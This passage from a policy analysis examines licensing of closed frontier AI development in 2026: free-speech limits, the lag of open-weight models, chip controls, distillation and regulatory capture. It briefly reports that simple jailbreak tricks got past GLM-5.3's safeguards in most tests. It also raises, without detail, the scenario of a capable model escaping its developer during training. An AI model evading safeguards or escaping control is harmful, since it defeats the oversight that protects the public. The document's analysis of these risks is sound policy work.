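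Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, supports their conclusion for much the same reason, that weights mainly tell a machine what to do and even an expert cannot understand them by reading them. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who posts weights to protest regulation. He also accepts that people may have a right to use a model, but most do so through a company's service and don't need the weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against First Amendment protection for weights.

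In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) reaches nearly the opposite result. He sees algorithms mostly as instructions, which courts protect less strongly, but a language model's weights as a representation of human speech. Developers choose the texts a model learns from, much as an editor chooses what goes into an anthology. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that compiling other people's speech can itself be expression. Paradis adds that a digital photograph, like a model's weights, is an unreadable list of numbers until software decodes it. He would therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law.

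The photograph is a good answer to the claim that speech must be readable in its raw form, but it is less convincing as a comparison with weights. Decoding a photograph returns the picture the photographer chose to share, while a model produces answers its developer never saw. The argument from editing is stronger, since a law that forbade training on certain political views would clearly regulate expression. But a rule that applied to every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever its training texts, would leave the developer's editorial choices alone, and a court would have good reason to apply only intermediate scrutiny. Researchers who exchange weights to study how models work might still have a claim under Krause's test, because they use the files to communicate with one another.

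A separate dispute is whether a model's answers are speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that they are, and Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) argues that at least many of them are. The first court to face the question said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to decide that they were, and the case settled. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the answers as the user's speech, without giving the model its own rights.

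### Could a licence pass as an administrative restraint?

If weights or outputs do count as speech, requiring a licence to release them is a form of prior restraint. Courts permit some such licences. Maryland once required cinemas to get a censor's approval before showing a film, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court objected to the state's procedure but did not forbid film licensing altogether. Mark and Scher derive four conditions from this and later cases. The law must set clear standards, officials must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. The conditions are looser if the licence is unrelated to the content of speech.

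Most licensing proposals conflict with the last condition because they would make the developer prove that a model is safe. If nobody can prove whether the model is safe, Halden would lose under those proposals but win under *Freedman*. A company also cannot challenge a standard it isn't allowed to read, so the classified threshold in the White House's 2026 framework would be a poor basis for a compulsory licence.

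Safety tests might also face strict scrutiny in court, because a rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon depends on the content of the model's output. Mark and Scher think that the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban teaching even peaceful negotiation to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was coming. A rule against helping with biological weapons resembles that case fairly closely. Loss of control over AI is a more speculative risk, and judges may be less willing to accept it as a reason for such rules.

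Licensed closed development would be harder to defend in court than the scheme Mark and Scher describe. Their regulator could approve an open release once the developer had shown the model was safe, whereas a strictly closed regime would never approve one. They warn that outright prohibitions come close to classic prior restraint. A strictly closed regime would therefore depend heavily on courts agreeing that weights are not speech. A law that let developers apply for open release, even if few succeeded, would be much more likely to survive a court challenge.

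### What courts decided in 2026

The year's rulings did not settle whether these controls would be lawful. Commerce withdrew the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which left little for a judge to decide.

Anthropic won a different case in August, when a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the judge saw no credible threat and concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising the administration's position in contract talks. The ruling did not concern limits on building or releasing models, but it would help any developer who believed a regulator had refused a licence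 in retaliation.

Reporting duties are also being challenged in court. California requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that this compels it to speak. According to LawAI, a judge refused in March to suspend the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Lawfare explains that judges disagree about when such disclosures count as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely, and about which test then applies. A licence would require much more information than California does, but Halden would give most of it to the regulator in confidence, which is easier to defend than making a company publish it.

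## Could the controls hold if other countries stayed outside them?

Even a law that survived every American court challenge would bind only the developers an American regulator can reach. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3, could keep training models without a licence and publishing the weights, and Americans could keep downloading them. The United States would then bear the burdens of licensing and secrecy, while the abilities it wanted to contain would still reach everyone a few months later. Whether the controls would still be worth having depends on how long that delay is and whether governments can lengthen it.

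### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, counting from the first day the public could use a closed model that matched the open-weight model's score on a combined index. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic had reached the same score with Fable 5.1. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American ban on open releases would therefore have removed Ergo but not Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable model that people could download.

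Most other estimates put open-weight models further behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of the institute's own estimates, including one from May for general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking, where the best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

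| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| LessWrong post | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| LessWrong post | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

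The choice of task explains some of the spread. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on short hacking exercises, but only one from the previous November on longer attacks. Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can practise on the questions or train on them by accident. Old benchmarks also hide real gaps once every model scores near the maximum. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore rescales scores so that the best result in each period counts as 100.

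These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so they probably understate how far ahead the leading developers are. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

The date on which a particular dangerous ability becomes freely available matters more to a regulator than the average. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself about five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers also found the model dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell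 and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one AISI tried. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 and one other model from foreigners. By November anyone could download a model with roughly the same hacking ability as Mythos 5.

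### How capability crosses borders

Releasing weights is one way capability can spread. The table shows how much controls imposed by one country, or a small group, would slow six routes.

| Route | Chip controls | Research limits | Publication limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Slow the next model, not copies of this one | No effect on foreign developers | Stop domestic releases only |
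| Published methods | Limit who can use them at large scale | Reduce new domestic methods | Stop domestic papers only |
| Theft | Limit how many copies a thief can run | Leave less to steal | None |
| Researchers who move | Make foreign laboratories less attractive | Reduce what they know | Little |
| Rented computing | Strong, if host countries cooperate | None | None |
| Training on another model's outputs | Some, because the new model still needs chips | Little | None |

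Published methods now flow out of China as well as into it. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, relays Moonshot's claim that K3's gains came mainly from its own changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot has an interest in saying so, because American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying. But if much of the gain was Moonshot's own work, American secrecy about methods would not have stopped K3.

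Preventing theft requires security rules. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. The stolen files concerned chips and data centres, and would help a country build hardware that export controls stop it from buying. A licence could have required Google to watch for such copying, but a ban on publishing papers would not have prevented it.

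Limits on the movement of researchers would probably achieve less than many people expect. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Chip controls may affect these researchers more than any employment rule would. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information, describes a researcher at a leading Chinese company who, like many colleagues, is thinking of giving up AI training because of the new American restrictions.

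Rented computing has been a very large gap in the controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Parekh reports that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips this way and that those chips were vital to training K3. The American rule of 19 November is meant to close this route. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, which is good evidence that the rule is having an effect.

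### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation is the hardest of these routes to close because the developer of a closed model sells the outputs that a rival needs. The rival only has to open accounts, often through intermediaries, and send large numbers of questions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

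According to Parekh, Anthropic and OpenAI began trying much harder in September to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. Chinese researchers say the companies' newer models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. A fingerprint can help a company show afterwards that a rival trained on its outputs, but it doesn't prevent the training. Weaker answers do more to prevent it, but honest customers who look suspicious may get them too.

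How much Chinese developers depend on distillation is disputed. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, then three to six months, could widen to nine if the companies shut distillation down completely. 佘 argues that Moonshot improved on K3 after the crackdown had started, which would be hard to explain if Chinese models were mere copies. The timing weakens this argument, because K3.1 Pro came out in late October and Moonshot could have trained it partly on answers collected before September. The DeepSeek estimate is more informative, because its researchers had no reason to exaggerate their dependence on American models in an internal discussion. Even so, they expected Chinese models to reach the same capability after nine months.

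### Could a coalition hold back everyone else?

Supporters of the regime reply that the United States would not act alone. If the countries that control chip design, chipmaking machines, advanced factories and large cloud services worked together, developers outside the group would run short of computing power whatever they knew about algorithms. Belfield notes that the goods covered by nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The chips are also concentrated, with 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

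China's own chip industry is the main test of this reply. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 25 times as much total computing power.

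Huawei is expected to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, and Chinese replacements probably won't be ready before 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by making larger chips and connecting 8,192 of them in one system. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but its AI chips won't have this until 2030, while Nvidia's are expected to have it in 2028.

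These figures support the claim that a coalition can keep China far behind in total computing power, but they don't show that it can stop China from training frontier models. An Ascend 950 has about half the power of an H100, so 1.5 million of them would equal about 750,000 H100s. The outside estimate for Mythos assumed 200,000 H100s for three months. The chips Huawei makes in a year could in theory support three such runs at once, although Chinese companies also need chips to serve their customers.

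In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that its working chips were equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, Colossus 2, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. But at 40% of peak speed, the Huawei campus could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 days. A run the size of the Mythos estimate would take between seven and eight months, or 4 to 17 months across the 90% range.

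So China's hardware is four years behind, but its models are only months behind. Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, distillation and good engineering explain part of the difference. The US government and American companies did not seriously restrict rented chips and distillation until the last few months of 2026, so nobody has yet seen how Chinese developers perform without them. The gap between models may well grow past nine months, since DeepSeek's researchers made their estimate before the rule on rented chips. But a coalition would be slowing a country that can already train large models, and the compute needed to match any given model keeps falling.

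### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes rewarding countries that join the controls with access to the most advanced chips. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier training, check that each country's regulator enforced them, promote research and share the benefits of AI. Only countries with a regime certified by the agency could import the chips. Belfield calls this import rule the Secure Chips Agreement and compares it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

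Belfield would build it in four phases:

- every advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry;
- officials follow chips from owner to owner and carry out random audits;
- manufacturers add hardware features to the chips that help with enforcement;
- members extend the agreement so that it reinforces the agency's own safeguards and monitoring.

The order makes sense because each phase is useful even if the next one fails. A registry, for example, would help catch smugglers whether or not engineers produced reliable hardware controls. Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or decades to build.

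The incentive would work best on countries that want to host data centres but cannot make the chips. Malaysia or Brazil would have good reason to accept inspections, and once they did, a Chinese company would find it much harder to rent chips there unnoticed. The agreement could therefore close most of the rental market even if China did not sign it.

Access to better chips is a much weaker inducement for China. Parekh, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China. A government that has accepted worse chips for the sake of independence will not open its laboratories to inspectors in exchange for better ones, unless it also fears what unregulated AI might do. The coalition also has less to offer every year that Huawei's production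 grows. If Somala and Bye are right, the coalition's bargaining advantage will be large until about 2030 and uncertain after that.

### What is a delay worth?

Supporters can also accept that the controls are imperfect and argue that even a few months' lead is useful. Project Glasswing is their best example. According to Fasano and colleagues, it gave defenders time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Defenders would get the same head start with each new model, as long as frontier models stayed closed and ahead of what attackers had.

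After finding a flaw, defenders still have to get the fix to users. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked out its attacks by studying fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered. A five-month delay is long enough to repair a browser, but moving the world's most important computer systems to new encryption will take until 2030 even on the British timetable. The delay helps even less against biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment take years to stockpile. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky biology tasks that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it.

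A licence can also shorten the delay it is supposed to protect. A three-month approval period for every American release would use up the whole lead that Raschka measures between public models. The licensed developer might still have the better model in its own laboratory, and rivals would have to wait longer for outputs to distil. But defenders would benefit only if the regulator allowed them access during the review, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. To make good use of the delay, the regulator would have to let hospitals, banks and software makers use the model early, giving more people access to a model it is trying to keep secure.

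Chinese chip production limits how long this strategy can last. The delay will probably last as long as Chinese developers are short of computing power, which current estimates put at several more years. After that, the licensing countries would need either an agreement with China or defences that worked against widely available models.

### How the MIRI draft deals with outsiders

Scher and colleagues don't think a small group of countries could make the controls work for long. Without worldwide enforcement, they expect a developer elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, even if China joined an American pause. The coalition they propose would therefore try to bring in nearly every country. It would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and they expect the combined influence of the United States and China to persuade most governments.

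A state that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the materials and machines for making them. The coalition could then apply sanctions and visa bans. If the country still kept developing superintelligence, members would disrupt the project. Members that broke the rules could face the same measures. These threats would be credible against a small country that imports its chips, but much less so against the United States or China, since each could block a challenge inspection of its own laboratories. If one of them cheated, the other would have to decide on its own how to respond.

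Disruption could mean anything from a cyberattack to an air strike. The Horinger campus is clearly visible in commercial satellite images, so a government could easily find a site that size to attack. Governments building such sites would know this too, and would probably bury the next data centre or split it into smaller ones. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons programme in secret. Barnett and Scher themselves rated the risk of war as high in a world where states restrain one another by threatening sabotage.

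The danger is greatest when governments disagree about the threat. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that shares this view might consider a limited strike on a data centre justified, while one that regards the data centre as an ordinary investment would see an unprovoked attack. Chip controls could also raise the risk of a war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. China claims the island, and would have less to lose from a war if it were permanently cut off from Taiwanese chips.

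Licensed closed development would have more trouble than a halt in justifying action against countries outside it. Under the MIRI draft, everybody stops training frontier models, so a country that trains one is doing something the enforcers have given up. American companies would go on building such models under a licensing regime, while the coalition punished a Chinese company for doing the same without an acceptable licence. Sanctions might survive that complaint, as the unequal rules on nuclear weapons have, but the lack of a licence would be a very poor reason to use force. Licensing states would realistically have to rely on withholding chips and accept that some unlicensed models will be built anyway.

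### Where diplomacy stands

The international proposals of late 2026 would require much less. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

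On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

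As described, neither the Paris Call nor the British proposal would limit chips, algorithm research or publication. Both could still help a later licensing system. Shared testing would give regulators in different countries a common way to describe what a model can do, and incident alerts would give them evidence for stricter rules. The G20 is also a better place than the Paris Call to involve the two leading powers, the United States and China, because both are members. But an agreement that humans should stay in control would not require Moonshot to apply for a licence or stop Z.ai from publishing its next set of weights.

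## What would the regime cost, and who would gain power from it?

Licensed closed development would burden the countries that adopted it even if Chinese developers carried on as before. Inspectors would probably be one of the cheaper parts. A thousand inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $300 million a year, less than the roughly $346 million Halden would pay to rent chips for its 72-day run. The larger burdens are slower research, weaker competition, new powers for officials to abuse, and surveillance of researchers and chip owners.

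### What secrecy did to American inventors

The best evidence on lost research comes from patents. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the about 11,200 secrecy orders that the American Patent Office issued during the Second World War. The orders covered roughly one patent application in 25, for inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. Inventors could not appeal them, but a 1951 law later gave them that right. The office cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

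Officials had picked the more important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing secret and ordinary patents would be misleading. Gross instead relied on the fact that secrecy ended on the same date for all of them, so an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years but one from mid-1945 for only a few months. If secrecy held back later inventors, they should have cited the 1940 group less often, relative to open patents of the same type and year. This was true among companies without wartime research contracts, whose later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940.

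The loss was mostly a delay. The gap appeared in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions.

Companies with a large share of their wartime patent applications under secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without a government customer. Gross cannot tell how many stopped inventing and how many only stopped applying for patents. Secrecy did work during the war, since new technical words from the secret patents spread through books and other patents only from 1945.

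These results apply only partly to AI. The leading American AI companies already hide their best methods, so a secrecy rule would mainly silence universities and the developers that still publish. Everyone could also still read Chinese papers. But the wartime orders ended after a few years, while licensed closed development has no end date, and AI moves faster than wartime engineering did. Secrecy delayed the earliest patents by about two and a half years. At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, a delay that long would postpone a 16-fold saving in compute.

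Supporters of research limits want to slow follow-on work on frontier training, but officials would struggle to confine the delay to that work, and the hospital's X-ray procedure might go unpublished too. Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to patents from companies with government research contracts, which could ask permission to share inventions with their suppliers. Letting licensed companies and vetted universities exchange methods might likewise keep more research going, though more people could then leak those methods.

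### Science on closed models

Closing weights would also hinder research in the many fields where scientists use AI models as tools. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues examined about half a million papers for *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) and found that 78% of the general-purpose models scientists adopted since 2019 were open-weight. Scientists retrained or otherwise adapted the open models in 40% of cases, compared with 18% for closed ones.

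Use of closed models is growing faster, however, and it has made some research impossible to repeat. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, about a third relied on at least one version that the company has since shut down. For 1,348 papers, all the closed models they used from these companies have been shut down.

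The regime would also hinder safety research. Interpretability researchers usually need a model's weights to study the computations inside it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for this work, and for evaluating and comparing models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Microsoft published in July, adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that open weights don't necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access may help attackers more than defenders. The letter's argument is stronger for finding faults than for fixing them in copies that people have already downloaded.

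Most scientists, though, don't use open models near the frontier. In Dong and colleagues' sample, the median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion words or parts of words takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the usual licensing threshold, so it wouldn't need a licence. Small models might still improve more slowly, since their developers learn from the methods and outputs of larger ones. And anyone studying dangers that appear only in the largest models needs access to them.

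A licence could provide that access by obliging Halden to let vetted outsiders experiment on the weights inside its secure site, and to keep old versions for researchers who need to repeat a result. This would go further than Project Glasswing, whose members do not get the weights, according to The Next Web, and so cannot study how the model works. Researchers would also need a right to publish, so that someone who discovered that Halden's safeguards failed wouldn't need Halden's permission to report it.

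### Who gains from a licence?

Anderljung and colleagues, early supporters of licensing, accepted in 2023 that it could harm competition by centralising power in the licensed companies, and that regulators who depended on industry experts might drift towards the industry's views. This drift, usually called regulatory capture, need not involve corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. A regulator that wants to know how to test models will naturally ask the people who build them, and will probably hire some of those people.

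*Against AI regulatory capture*, a 2026 column in The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning. The board controlled American airline routes and in 40 years never approved a new major long-distance airline. Applicants had to show that the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could object. Congress began dismantling the board's controls in 1978 but kept safety certification, which had never required applicants to prove public need. An AI licence modelled on safety certification would go to every company that met the standard.

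Even an open licence would favour large companies, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If an application cost $10 million in staff, testing and security, it would add about 3% to Halden's bill for chips. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost only about $7 million at the same prices, so the application would more than double the total. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that only large laboratories might be able to afford compliance.

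As training gets cheaper, the licence may become what keeps new companies out, for example once a capability that cost $350 million to develop costs $7 million. This weakens the standard answer that small firms cannot afford a frontier run anyway. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for approving frontier models, counts the small number of developers as a reason why approval would be practical. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that preserving such a bottleneck artificially could concentrate the industry and invite capture. Wartime secrecy orders affected large firms less, and Gross suggests that established companies may even benefit if secrecy holds back their rivals.

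Critics have accused Anthropic in particular, which did not sign the July letter, of wanting to shield its closed models from competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports the accusation and Amodei's denial. In September Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor, warned that safety rules backed by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. A company can sincerely fear its technology and still profit from the rules it proposes, so arguments about motive settle little. OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they keep their best models closed.

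Several measures could reduce established companies' advantage. If the regulator published its criteria and deadlines, a new company would know what it had to prove and would have grounds to sue if officials treated a rival more favorably. Outside researchers with access to the models would give the regulator a second source of expertise. Antitrust authorities could examine mergers between licensed companies and exclusive deals for chips. They could also monitor the meetings where these companies exchange safety information, because competitors who meet regularly can divide up customers or agree on prices.

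Competition from open-weight models limits what a closed developer can charge, and these remedies would not fully replace it. Downloaded models also protect customers from losing a service overnight, as Fable 5's customers did in June, because a customer such as a hospital can keep running the model on its own computers.

### What could officials do with these powers?

A licensing official could approve models, see inside laboratories and hold back papers. The Center for American Progress describes three ways to abuse such powers, all of them hypothetical:

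- before an election, the administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refuses the Democratic National Committee;
- the president blocks one company's model and approves a competitor's, in which the president or the president's family has invested;
- officials secretly demand changes to a model's content before they allow its release.

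The Center is a critic of the Trump administration and offers no evidence that any of this has happened, but real events give its concern some support. In August a judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and the president's order against "woke AI" shows an interest in what models tell people. The June export controls are weaker evidence because, as the Center accepts, another administration might have imposed them too.

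Demands about content would be especially hard to detect because they could look like ordinary safety regulation. An official who disliked a model's answers about an election could call them a misinformation risk and ask for another month of tests. Halden would lose about $144 million if it had to keep its rented chips idle that month, so it would probably change the answers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a regulator might also demand backdoors or force companies to help intelligence services.

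The Center wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions on models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Disclosure would do the most to prevent favouritism, since the party or company left out would learn what its rival had received. Courts can examine an official's reasons, but they may be too slow to help a company whose product is offline. Commerce withdrew its June directive before any judge had ruled on its legality.

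A congressional override would be the weakest safeguard. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. A better rule would make every restriction expire after a fixed period unless Congress voted to extend it, so that inaction favoured the developer. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders expire, but the commerce secretary can keep renewing them by making new findings.

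Scher and colleagues concede that a government could use parts of their draft for authoritarian ends, including the centralisation of chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. They think the present course is more dangerous. If a private company builds superintelligence with little public oversight, they argue, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. Their draft would prevent that by stopping anyone from building superintelligence. To limit abuse of the powers it creates, they would share control among several countries, keep the powers narrow and make their use transparent.

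This argument is much stronger for a halt than for licensed closed development. Under a halt, officials would control the monitoring system, but nobody would have a superintelligence to misuse. Under licensing, a few companies would keep building more capable models, and the government would gain power over those companies. That power could restrain their executives or give the president a share in what the companies had built.

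### Watching researchers and chip owners

The burden on chip owners depends mostly on how small a cluster they have to register. Monitoring researchers is more intrusive, because it tracks people and what they know, and it would produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences were secretly working on banned methods. A screening system that caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce about 720 suspects, 700 of them innocent. Any of them could lose a job or a visa because of an investigation.

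The regime could also drive scientists abroad. In 1950 the American government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, on suspicion of communist sympathies. Qian spent five years under restrictions, left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme. Many researchers at American AI companies are also foreign citizens, and a rival country would want to hire them.

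Scher and colleagues argue that restricting research now would avoid much wider surveillance later. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a register that began at 1,000 H100s would have to include single chips in just over six years, and eventually home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think doing so would be wrong even if it worked.

Putting researchers under surveillance to spare everyone else makes sense if research on better methods stops. Under licensed closed development it would continue at Halden and its competitors, and each time a method leaked, inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. Surveillance of researchers could therefore fail to spare anyone else. A government could reduce the harm by requiring a warrant to search homes and private messages, and by deleting records after a short period. It could also rely more on logs of what AI models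 do.

### Could lighter measures do the job?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look beyond attempts to stop their spread and favour a broad set of defences. These centre on societal resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and failures and recover from them, which they call the most neglected defence at present. Their view builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to improve quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society.

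Slow institutions may delay AI's benefits more than its misuse. A hospital may take years to replace vulnerable software, while a criminal with a good hacking model can exploit that software immediately. If so, resilience would require governments to push hospitals and other institutions to change faster. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes a similar problem in American critical infrastructure, where the use of AI is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

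Other measures would put pressure on developers without requiring them to get permission to train models. Transparency rules could make them publicly disclose safety plans, test results and serious incidents. Audits could check these disclosures, but someone must have the power to act on the results. On 29 September, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, it left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

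Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes, which gives it a reason to be careful without an official approving each decision. It works best for harms the developer can afford. If Halden had $3 billion and its model caused a $10 trillion catastrophe, the victims would recover 0.03% of their losses. Compulsory insurance would raise that share somewhat, but no insurer could cover the whole loss.

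Resilience has the advantage of working no matter who built the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the check works the same whether the customer got the design from Halden's model or from a copy of Kimi K3.

The main objection to all these measures is that they may come too late. *Certified Safe* describes an American company that in 1937 sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It killed more than 100 people, and Congress began requiring evidence of safety the next year. Inspectors could track down the remaining bottles, but nobody can collect every copy of a model's weights. Scher and colleagues expect AI to produce at least one catastrophically dangerous technology that is too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, they say,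 attackers may strike first. Amodei makes the same argument about biology.

This is a strong case for testing models before release, but a weaker one for keeping every frontier model closed permanently. Amodei supports compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and opposes a ban on open weights. A government could block the release of models that failed tests for biological or hacking risks and use lighter measures for the rest. Officials would still need the power to block releases, so the dangers of capture and political abuse would remain. But most research could stay public, and the government would need to watch far fewer people.

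Scher and colleagues would object that testing before release also comes too late to prevent loss of control, because a sufficiently capable model might escape while its developer was still training or testing it. If they are right, keeping the weights closed would not prevent this either.
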